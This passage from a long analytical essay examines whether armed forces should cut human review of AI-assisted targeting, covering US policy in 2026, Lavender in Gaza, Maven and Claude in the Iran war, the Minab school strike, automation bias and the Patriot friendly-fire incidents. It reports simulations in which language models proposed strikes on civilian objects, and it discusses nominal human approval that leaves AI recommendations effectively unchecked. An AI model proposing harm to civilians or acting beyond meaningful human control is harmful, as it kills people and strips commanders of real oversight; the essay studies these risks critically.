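The argument that armed forces should reduce human review requires all three premises to hold for the same operation. They plausibly do for the ship with 35 seconds, but a general policy would need them to hold across a much wider range of operations.

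### Does the faster side win?

The faster side usually wins a contest between a ship and a missile, but wars are less simple. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that the United States failed to win decisively in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite its highly advanced military. Better tactics do not necessarily produce a better strategy, and a weaker enemy may care more about the outcome.

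A slower enemy can also avoid the fights that a faster army is good at, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents of an AI-enabled army to do so. These opponents might instead feed the army's software false data, spread disinformation, or exploit moral controversy to divide its alliances. Wars could then become longer and less decisive, even if each strike took less time.

The war in Ukraine is a common example of how technology is changing combat. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, attributes about 70 per cent of Russian casualties to drones. But it says Ukraine turned to drones because they were cheap, at a time when it had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia. This is good evidence for using cheap weapons in large numbers, but it gives little indication of whether either side gained by removing people from decisions.

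Speed still matters in battle. A brigade that takes six hours to respond to a tank column may find the column behind its lines, and by then no strategy will help it. The case for speed is reasonable for fights where the situation changes faster than the slower side can follow, but it does not extend to whole wars.

### Is human review the bottleneck?

A hypothetical brigade needs 25 minutes to find a rocket launcher, 5 minutes for an officer to review the target, 20 to get a drone into position and 10 for its final approach. The total is 60 minutes, and dropping the review would save 8 per cent of that. If AI cut the search to one minute, the total would fall to 36 minutes and the review would take up 14 per cent of it.

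The Cipher Brief is right that human review becomes more noticeable as everything else speeds up. A drone still needs time to fly to its target, but cyber defence involves no such travel time. If software takes two minutes to find a flaw and write a repair, and the reviewer takes an hour, the reviewer causes nearly all of the delay. This is one reason the argument is stronger for networks than for artillery.

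The slowest stage of a process limits its throughput. An artillery unit that can check 60 targets a day but has shells for only 40 will not strike more targets by checking each one less thoroughly.

Goldfarb and Lindsay find that automating one step has often strained the others. For example, armies with digital sensors could observe far more of the battlefield, but then needed larger headquarters and better-educated staff to make sense of the data. AI may relieve that overload by interpreting the data, but it also produces many more predictions for someone to act on.

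They explain this with an analogy from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and also want more butter. When software makes predictions easier to produce, armies likewise want more judgment to use with them. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay add that predictions also need good data, and warn that both the data and the judgment may be missing in war.

On this view, if human judgment is the bottleneck, as it may well be, an army should train and employ more people who have it. Supporters of thinner review draw the opposite lesson, but cutting review reduces the judgment that makes the extra predictions useful.

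Part of this argument is weaker than it was in 2020, when it was easier to say that machines predict and people judge. Language models now draft plans that trade speed against other aims, which looks much like judgment. But someone still has to decide whose priorities the plan should serve, and a commander who accepts the model's weighting of those aims without examining it leaves that decision to chance.

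### Is the speed worth the errors?

The answer depends on how much the saved time would help. The ship needs that time to survive, and an unnecessary shot over empty sea would do little harm. Saving time at the depot has no benefit, so it doesn't justify even a small increase in errors.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how good the data are and how clear the goal is. Automation suits supply work, which often has plentiful data and clear goals, while people have the advantage in strategy, where data are sparse and goals are disputed. Automation is riskiest when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because the machine will act on false information to achieve the goal. Their example is a targeting error in which an autonomous weapon fires on civilians or friendly troops. Planned strikes can fall into this category too, since an order to destroy every depot on a list is clear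 even if the list is out of date.

Errors do military as well as moral harm. A strike on the wrong building uses up a weapon and leaves the intended target intact. Helen Toner, who leads the Georgetown centre, told the Associated Press that commanders want to use lethal force at scale while avoiding friendly fire, civilian casualties and misidentified targets. Commanders therefore have reasons to value review beyond any rule that requires it.

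Shortening review also makes it harder to see how many errors get through, because reviewers' rejections are a record of how often the software is wrong. If an army cuts review from five minutes to thirty seconds and rejections fall by half, its commanders cannot tell from that figure whether the software improved or the reviewers missed more mistakes.

### When both sides are fast

The argument for speed is usually based on one side being fast and the other slow. If both sides cut back on review, each may end up no faster relative to the other, and both will have less control.

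Two rival fleets might have drones patrolling the same stretch of sea. If one side's drone jams the other's radio, the second side's software might treat this as the start of an attack and fire, and the first side's software might fire back. If each response takes five seconds, ten responses take 50 seconds, and the officers on watch may still be working out what the first one meant.

Lindsay's 2024 paper gives another reason to worry about forces that depend on speed and surprise. In a standard theory of war, states fight partly because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve. A state can reduce that uncertainty by showing what its forces can do. But forces that depend on speed and surprise lose some of their advantage if the enemy knows about them beforehand, so the state has an incentive to hide them. Hidden forces cannot deter the enemy, and either side may miscalculate.

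Deception adds to the danger of acting quickly. In August 2026, a US Special Operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception raises the chances of a large conflict (Tucker, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026). A forged radio message does more harm if the receiving system acts on it within seconds than if an officer has ten minutes to call the supposed sender.

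The danger of runaway escalation is still mostly theoretical. Goldfarb and Lindsay question the common claim that AI will speed up combat and make accidental escalation more likely. They expect confusion and controversy to slow decisions instead. Both outcomes are possible in the same war, since an exchange lasting less than a minute could begin a conflict that lasts for years.

### The American case in 2026

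US policy in 2026 put great weight on speed. In an AI strategy that Hegseth signed in January, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins". The department also says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.

Most of the strategy concerns how quickly the department acquires AI, not how quickly anyone approves a strike. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and he lists testing and certification among the areas where obstacles must be removed. NSPM-11 continued this approach in June. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting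 adoption first, which drops several layers of review before deployment but keeps human accountability.

Buying AI faster can weaken control even if operators still have as much time to review each target, because each new model makes their experience with the old one less useful. Testers also have less time to warn anyone about the new model's weaknesses.

Hegseth's judgment about risk is hard to accept as it stands because it covers every use of AI. It is plausible for supply software and missile defences, but not for the depot, where waiting does almost no harm. The strategy also includes a project called Agent Network, which develops AI agents for use "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the judgment could apply to decisions about individual strikes.

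The Joint Staff addressed those decisions more directly when it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but the Joint Staff foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is roughly the step from human approval to human veto on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

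The same document tells the military to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and says automation does not replace human thinking. It also expects AI to increase the tempo of operations. These aims conflict if the same number of people must monitor more actions per hour, because each person then has less time per action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both claims could be accurate today, since the doctrine presents AI-initiated action as a future step. The official did not explain which decisions count as critical.

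In a memorandum on defence against drones, signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth treats delay more carefully. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the necessary information. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that, under the version of 5 November, officials are to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

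It is sensible to count delay as a risk, because a base that waits eight months for permission to use a jammer goes without one for that time. The memorandum is also more defensible than the January strategy because it leaves commanders to compare the two risks in each case, whereas the strategy fixes the result beforehand. It does favour approval, since officials must justify a refusal in writing and may find it easier to approve. But it mostly speeds up paperwork and leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. It does not shorten the 100 seconds that defenders have when a small drone appears 2 kilometres away, flying at 20 metres per second.

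Two days after signing it, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and robots throughout the armed forces, and said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The command would join 11 existing combatant commands. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Vincent reports that officials want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, though the officials wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if no legislation passed. The command's approved mission emphasises building affordable unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange". This plan is about numbers and production, so an army could carry it out without shortening its reviews.

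### What rivals and allies are doing

Supporters of speed often justify it by what they expect adversaries to do. The Cipher Brief asserts that adversaries are moving toward machine speed faster than the United States, but gives no evidence about their armed forces. The administration, however, describes the United States as ahead. Hegseth's strategy refers to building on an American lead, and President Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody."

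China could give weaker AI more freedom, so an American lead in AI does not refute the worry. Evidence that China is buying AI weapons would not be enough to confirm it, because buying them does not show that the army can use them well. Goldfarb and Lindsay asked in 2020 whether the Chinese army had the technical skill, flexible organisation and operational experience to do so. An army that lacked these strengths might strike quickly but often miss what matters. Showing that Americans must reduce their own human review would require evidence that China has removed people from particular decisions and gained an advantage by doing so.

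According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the November 2024 version of JSP 936 sets "appropriate human oversight" as Britain's formal standard. The ministry's wider doctrine refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording could allow a ship's crew only a veto while requiring human approval for a planned strike. British practice could also become much faster without any change to the text, so readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether Britain is following the American shift.

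### Caution among commanders

Some senior American officers are more hesitant than the official texts. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May 2026 that troops must be "very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but said people must first be confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend. That requires commanders to be able to predict what a system will do, and making the system faster does not help with that.

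When the Associated Press asked about these remarks, a Pentagon official said the department was focusing on tools that help troops identify targets faster and so speed up strikes. Bradley's colleagues described a different use for the time AI saves. Melissa Johnson, the command's senior acquisition official, said AI should reduce the mental work of mundane tasks and enhance operators' judgment. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that during the Iran war his troops used AI to convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds so they could share it with drone operators. A mistake in that conversion could expose a secret, but the operators get the information sooner and have more time to think about it.

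Time that AI saves early in the kill chain can be used for an earlier strike or a longer review. The 2026 strategy orders officials to measure deployment speed and operational cycle time, and senior leaders receive reports on both every month. A longer review would make cycle time worse, even if it prevented a mistaken strike.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). If the witnesses are right, the Pentagon could keep a human in the loop for every critical decision and still not control the resulting strikes.

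## The difference between approving a strike and controlling it

Whether those witnesses are right depends on what happens when a person approves a strike. An approval is nominal if the person signs off without the time, information, competence or authority to refuse. A person has effective control if they could have decided differently and doing so would have changed the outcome. The two can look identical in a log, since both appear as a name and a time beside a target.

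Even a careful refusal does not always prevent a strike. An officer might reject the barn as a target after a long check, and the program might then send it to another officer, who approves it. The first officer could have approved or rejected the target, but that decision did not change what happened to the barn.

### Four conditions

An officer who reviews a target needs enough time, some information from outside the system, the competence to judge it, and the authority to refuse. An investigator could use records to check each condition, though all of these records can be misleading.

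| Condition | Records to check | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | When the officer opened and approved each file, and what else was open | A file left open over lunch looks like a long review |
| Information from outside the system | Which sources the officer opened, their age and their origin | Two sources may copy the same database entry |
| Competence | Training on the current software, and results on test cases with known answers | A certificate may cover last year's version |
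| Authority to refuse | Refusals, who overruled them, and whether the strike went ahead | A lack of refusals may mean good targets or a powerless officer |

An officer can easily fail the information condition without noticing. Suppose a program lists a building as a barracks because of an old database entry. The officer checks a digital map that also labels it a barracks, but the map uses the same database, so the check adds no new evidence. A recent satellite photograph would be an independent check. The Cove proposes a script for legal officers that begins with this condition, asking whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI".

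Competence is hard to maintain when the software keeps changing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of advanced AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without expanding its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal staff to match. An officer could therefore have completed all the required training without being trained on the model in use.

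Commanders could test whether a lack of refusals is a bad sign by adding a few targets they know to be wrong to the queue, with a safeguard to stop any real strike. If the officers approved them all, good targets could not explain the lack of refusals. The test would not show which condition had failed, so an investigator would still have to ask the officers.

The Cove describes a harder case. At 2.47 in the morning, an allied army's software recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. An allied intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours studying the target's pattern of life. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 to give advice. The commander asks the allied cell a question and then authorises the strike, which goes well.

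The commander had the authority to refuse, but could check the cell's work only by asking the cell, so the approval was at least partly nominal. The strike may still have been under effective control if someone in the cell had studied the target properly and could have stopped it. In that case, the log should record that person's name as well as the commander's.

### What a thousand targets a day requires

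US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. One person approving all of them without a break would have had at most about 86 seconds for each on average (86,400 ÷ 1,000). This figure doesn't show whether the targets were checked properly, because many people may have shared the work.

But a headquarters can divide the work. Spending fifteen minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes 250 person-hours, which about 21 people could complete in one 12-hour shift. Staff can also review planned targets before a war starts. If the same 21 people had worked on the list for ten days, they could have spent about two and a half hours on each target.

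The headquarters would need more people, about 63, if an image analyst, a lawyer and a targeting officer each had to spend 15 minutes on every target. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, for the claim that the programme has sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. At that rate, each of the three roles would need about 104 people.

The number of targets therefore shows how many reviewers a force needed. Finding out how many it had and what they did would require staff rosters and review logs.

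### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that an Israeli army system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. He had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. His sources said that, early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the system was known to be wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The army has confirmed that Lavender exists, but it disputes the most serious claims about how officers used it.

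If this is accurate, the approvals were nominal, because confirming that a target is a man does not show whether the software has misclassified a civilian man as a militant. At an error rate of 10 per cent, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there wrongly.

The army rejects this account. According to The Cove, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, called the figures "baseless in fact", and said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". Officers may still have used them differently during heavy bombing. But the 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony, and even if it is right, an analyst might have examined the same person at length beforehand. Investigators would need logs from every stage to find out.

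Later writers disagree on whether the error rate is established. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists false-positive rates of 10 to 20 per cent as a documented finding, while The Cove (2026) treats the error rate, the review time and the number of targets as disputed.

The Cove argues that an army using AI recommendations on this scale needs a clear review procedure whichever figures are right. That is true, but the figures matter a great deal for judging what happened in Gaza. Under the alternative figures The Cove mentions, a list of 3,700 people and an error rate of 1 per cent, 37 people would have been wrongly listed, compared with 3,700 under the higher figures. The Cove also concludes that even if the army's review was adequate, its documentation could not withstand independent scrutiny.

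### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 kinds of data so that military staff can plan and direct operations on one platform. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day. This was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

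The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. At that rate, about seven people could have spent 15 minutes reviewing each target, so the pressure on reviewers was probably greatest at the start.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, publicly confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data. He presented the tools as an aid to leaders' decisions. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 120 House Democrats asked whether humans reviewed the AI's work, and at what point.

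Even basic facts about AI's role remain in dispute in Washington. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, quotes a senator who said in November that there was "no reason to believe" AI was involved in targeting, though she wanted to know for certain. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the other accounts of Maven's use, but it shows how little the Pentagon has explained.

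### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other counts exceed 170.

Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, although President Trump suggested that Iran was responsible. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the neighbouring military base. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch at the school.

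The public knows much less about what went wrong at Central Command. Anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation described a series of smaller failures to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times republished Bloomberg's account. Other outlets repeat Bloomberg's findings without independently confirming them.

According to the officials, the targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. An American analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that people reviewed the building again in later years without updating the main record. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

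The officials also said the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack had reduced the time for finalising targets. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare proposed target lists, but with Maven they did much of that work in minutes.

Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, the officials said, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the strike. After the strike, the company added functions that re-check the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies.

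None of this shows that AI caused the error. Maven may have ranked the school highly, or staff may have chosen it themselves from a list. No public evidence ties Claude to this target. The officials' account suggests a less direct role for AI, in which people skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or to stop looking for contrary evidence. But this explanation relies on anonymous officials' descriptions of a report that nobody outside the government can read.

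If the officials' account is right, the information condition failed most clearly. An officer could have studied the database entry for an hour without learning that the building was a school, though the 2018 image might have shown it within a minute. The competence condition also failed, because some staff misunderstood what Maven would check. The shortage of time made both problems harder to catch. The published account does not show whether anyone tried to refuse the target.

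### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon once had staff whose work might have supplied the missing information. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year.

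People with direct knowledge of the cuts told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had reduced several civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. One person who spends 15 minutes on each target can check 48 in a 12-hour day and would need about three weeks to check 1,000. Ten people would need just over two days.

Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to commanders' decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. A review might not have saved the school, but mapping the civilians around the site would at least have given someone a reason to check what the building was now being used for.

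### What the government has disclosed

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March 2026, after a preliminary review found that US forces were probably responsible for the strike. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October, officials said the main report had been nearly complete for months. But The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the midterms at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

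The elections have passed. As of 22 November, the government had still not officially said what caused the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on The Atlantic.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission's report is not binding but could support later cases in international courts. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

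Congress heard testimony on military AI in the same month, on 16 September, before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The warning about human approval that Oliverio reported came from witnesses at that hearing.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists nobody from Central Command or Palantir. The testimony therefore supports a general warning about nominal approval but cannot establish how Central Command reviewed the school.

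A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this might have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

### Who takes the blame

If an approval was nominal, it may be unfair to blame the person who gave it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, that person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected in bad weather and left the pilots to handle an unfamiliar situation, yet much of the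 public criticism fell on them.

Applied to targeting, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for approving a bad strike only to the extent that they could have recognised the problem and refused.
2. A nominal approver could not do one or both of these things.
3. Other people decided how many targets to strike, how many reviewers to employ and which software to use.

So most of the blame for a bad strike after a nominal approval belongs to the people who made those decisions.

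The best objection is that approvers choose to sign. An officer who knows there has been no time to check a target can say so, and signing anyway leads everyone else to believe that someone has checked it. The Cove ends by reminding officers that they can say no. This is a reason to leave some blame with the approver if refusing was a realistic option, but it does not excuse a commander who created a queue that nobody could review properly.

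Choosing the software also affects how many bad targets an approver has to catch. In Drinkall's simulations of international crises, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Both models are old and neither was adapted for military use, so these rates do not apply to current systems. But choosing Llama over Gemini would have given approvers almost four times as many unlawful proposals to stop.

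Drinkall also describes a "responsibility gap", in which humans and AI share a task in ways that obscure who is responsible. In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, people blame someone too readily. So far, the public record on Minab looks more like a responsibility gap. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data, some staff thought Maven would check it, and the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. This could change when the Pentagon releases its report. If the Pentagon blames one targeting officer and does not address the timetable, the staff cuts and the unconnected databases, the case will fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone well.

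### Was the older way of targeting better?

Defenders of AI targeting can reply that people made terrible mistakes without it. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that none of the databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location. The case closely resembles Minab, although no language model was involved.

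Mackiewicz lists two later American strikes among the errors to which automation or AI contributed. One hit a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and killed 42 civilians, and the other hit a family in Kabul in 2021 and killed 10. This classification is doubtful, because the US military's own inquiries attributed both strikes mostly to human error. In Kunduz, the crew attacked the wrong building after their equipment had directed them to an empty field. In Kabul, people watching a car mistook ordinary behaviour for preparation for an attack. If the inquiries were right, these strikes are better evidence of how badly people can perform on their own.

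Officers could also use the time AI saves to check targets. If ten officers each save four hours preparing a target list, they gain 40 hours, enough for 160 more 15-minute reviews. Palantir's new functions could help them by comparing old records with new images. Using AI this way could have prevented the Minab strike, but before the war the size and timetable of the opening attack took priority.

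These examples show that both ways of working can fail, but not which fails more often. Under the older system, officials had at least one way to learn from mistakes, since the Kabul strike led the Biden administration to build up the civilian-harm programme. The Trump administration cut that programme while Central Command was adopting Maven, so simply comparing strikes before and after Maven could not separate the effects of the two changes.

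A controlled trial could test how AI and independent checks affect targeting errors. Researchers would collect several hundred old target files for which investigators later established the truth, including some with outdated records like the one for Minab. They would randomly assign trained targeting staff to three groups of equal size with the same deadline. One group would work without AI, another would use AI and approve targets quickly, and the third would use AI but spend the time it saved on independent checks. Researchers would count the wrong targets each group approved, the valid targets it rejected, and the files it finished.

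Both the error rate and the total number of errors would matter. Suppose staff without AI approve 200 targets and get 2 per cent wrong, while staff with AI approve 1,000 and get 1 per cent wrong. AI has halved the error rate, but the number of mistaken strikes has risen from four to ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 800 additional strikes achieved, which no laboratory trial could measure.

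Besides the trial, independent investigators would need to examine a random sample of real strikes, including those that nobody had complained about. The defence bill before the House would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its Minab report within 30 days of completing it. The report would help explain one failure, but not how often reviewers approved or stopped other bad targets among the campaign's 13,000 strikes.

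## When trust in a system is well placed

Even officers with plenty of time cannot check every recommendation equally closely. They have to accept some as they stand, and which ones they accept depends largely on how much they trust the software.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Many researchers start from the 2004 definition by John Lee and Katrina See, two specialists in how people use machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. For example, a sailor needs to trust the radar about an aircraft that might attack the ship, unless the sailor can see the aircraft from the deck.

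Reliance is acting on a system's output. Trust makes reliance more likely, but each can occur without the other. A corporal may distrust a route-planning program and follow it anyway because the captain ordered it. A pilot may trust the autopilot completely and still fly by hand to stay in practice. A system is trustworthy if trust in it would be justified, and a crew's confidence does not make it more trustworthy.

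Some researchers combine trust with reliance. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition makes trust convenient to measure, but it doesn't account for people who use a system without trusting it. Lushenko (2023) had earlier described such a case in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, which called it a serious problem that officers can approve systems they do not trust.

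Trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See also considered the resolution of trust, which is how finely it tracks differences in reliability. A crew's trust has low resolution if they trust a system that is right 70 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Trust can also be more or less specific to a task or a time. A crew might trust a radar to follow ballistic missiles but not to tell one aircraft from another, or trust it in the morning but not in a sandstorm that afternoon.

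A system's trustworthiness can change during a single operation. In Drinkall's simulated crises, an average score for the risk of civilian harm in language models' proposals rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Staff who judged the models by their first few proposals would have trusted them too much by the end.

### How trust goes wrong

Suppose an air base has a radar that sounds an alarm when it detects a small drone. The alarm is reliable in clear air, but gulls often set it off when the fishing boats come in. Guards with calibrated trust act on an alarm at once when the air is clear and check a camera first when the boats are in.

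Guards who trust the radar too much jam everything it marks, so they repeatedly cut off the base's own radios when the radar mistakes gulls for drones. If they trust it too little, they mute the alarm after a week of false alarms, and a real drone reaches the fuel store. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's rejection of automated advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgment.

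The opposite fault is automation bias, or undue reliance on a machine, which may have contributed to the Minab strike. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the resulting errors into errors of commission and omission. A guard makes an error of commission by shooting at a track the system has labeled "hostile" although the camera shows the base's own survey drone. It is an error of omission if the guard hears a motor overhead but does nothing because no alarm has sounded.

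Complacency is a gradual loss of vigilance. After months of correct alarms, a guard looks at the sky less often and spends more of the shift on paperwork. This may not cause an accident for a long time, so complacency is hard to see in accident records.

Reliable automation encourages complacency. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors of automation bias when their aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still let fewer mistakes through. If a program is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch half the mistakes, 5 per cent get through. If a better program is wrong 2 per cent of the time and its users catch only one mistake in ten, 1.8 per cent get through. But a commander who assumes that users still catch half the mistakes will expect only 1 per cent to get through.

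### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. The probability that an alarm is right depends on what share of the objects the detector examines are targets. An operator might wrongly assume that it is always 95 per cent.

If 2 per cent are, then 1,000 vehicles on a road include 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones. The detector flags 19 of the 20 and 49 of the 980. It has raised 68 alarms, and only 19 of them, about 28 per cent, are right. As a formula:

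chance that an alarm is right = (0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

The detector classified 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker can truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, even though a broken detector that never raised an alarm would score 98 per cent.

The operator should trust this detector far more when it leaves a vehicle unflagged than when it flags one. Of the 932 vehicles it left unflagged, only one was a target. An operator who trusts both results equally will therefore trust at least one of them too much or too little.

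In an enemy assembly area where 40 per cent of the vehicles are military, the same detector would flag 380 military vehicles and 30 others for every 1,000 vehicles present, so about 93 per cent of its alarms would be right. Operators who learned to trust it there would trust the same software far too much on the road.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Suppose another sensor, just as accurate, examines the 68 flagged vehicles on the road. On average it confirms about 18 of the 19 targets and two or three of the 49 false alarms, so roughly 88 per cent of the confirmed alarms are right. If both sensors mistake long lorries for missile launchers, the second helps much less.

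### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of them fatal.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery's radar. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no valid reply. The battery's crew believed that a missile was about to hit them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

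The British inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms.

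Within days, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an Iraqi battery and fired at its radar, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot equipment showed an Iraqi ballistic missile where a US Navy F/A-18 was flying. The crew believed the display, and Patriot missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed the Patriot incidents on a series of human and mechanical failures. Kahn and colleagues report that the board found the Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software badly suited to the mission. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster, and had made it the default in its 2002 guidance. In at least some of the incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack on a wrongly identified track, though this approval was largely nominal.

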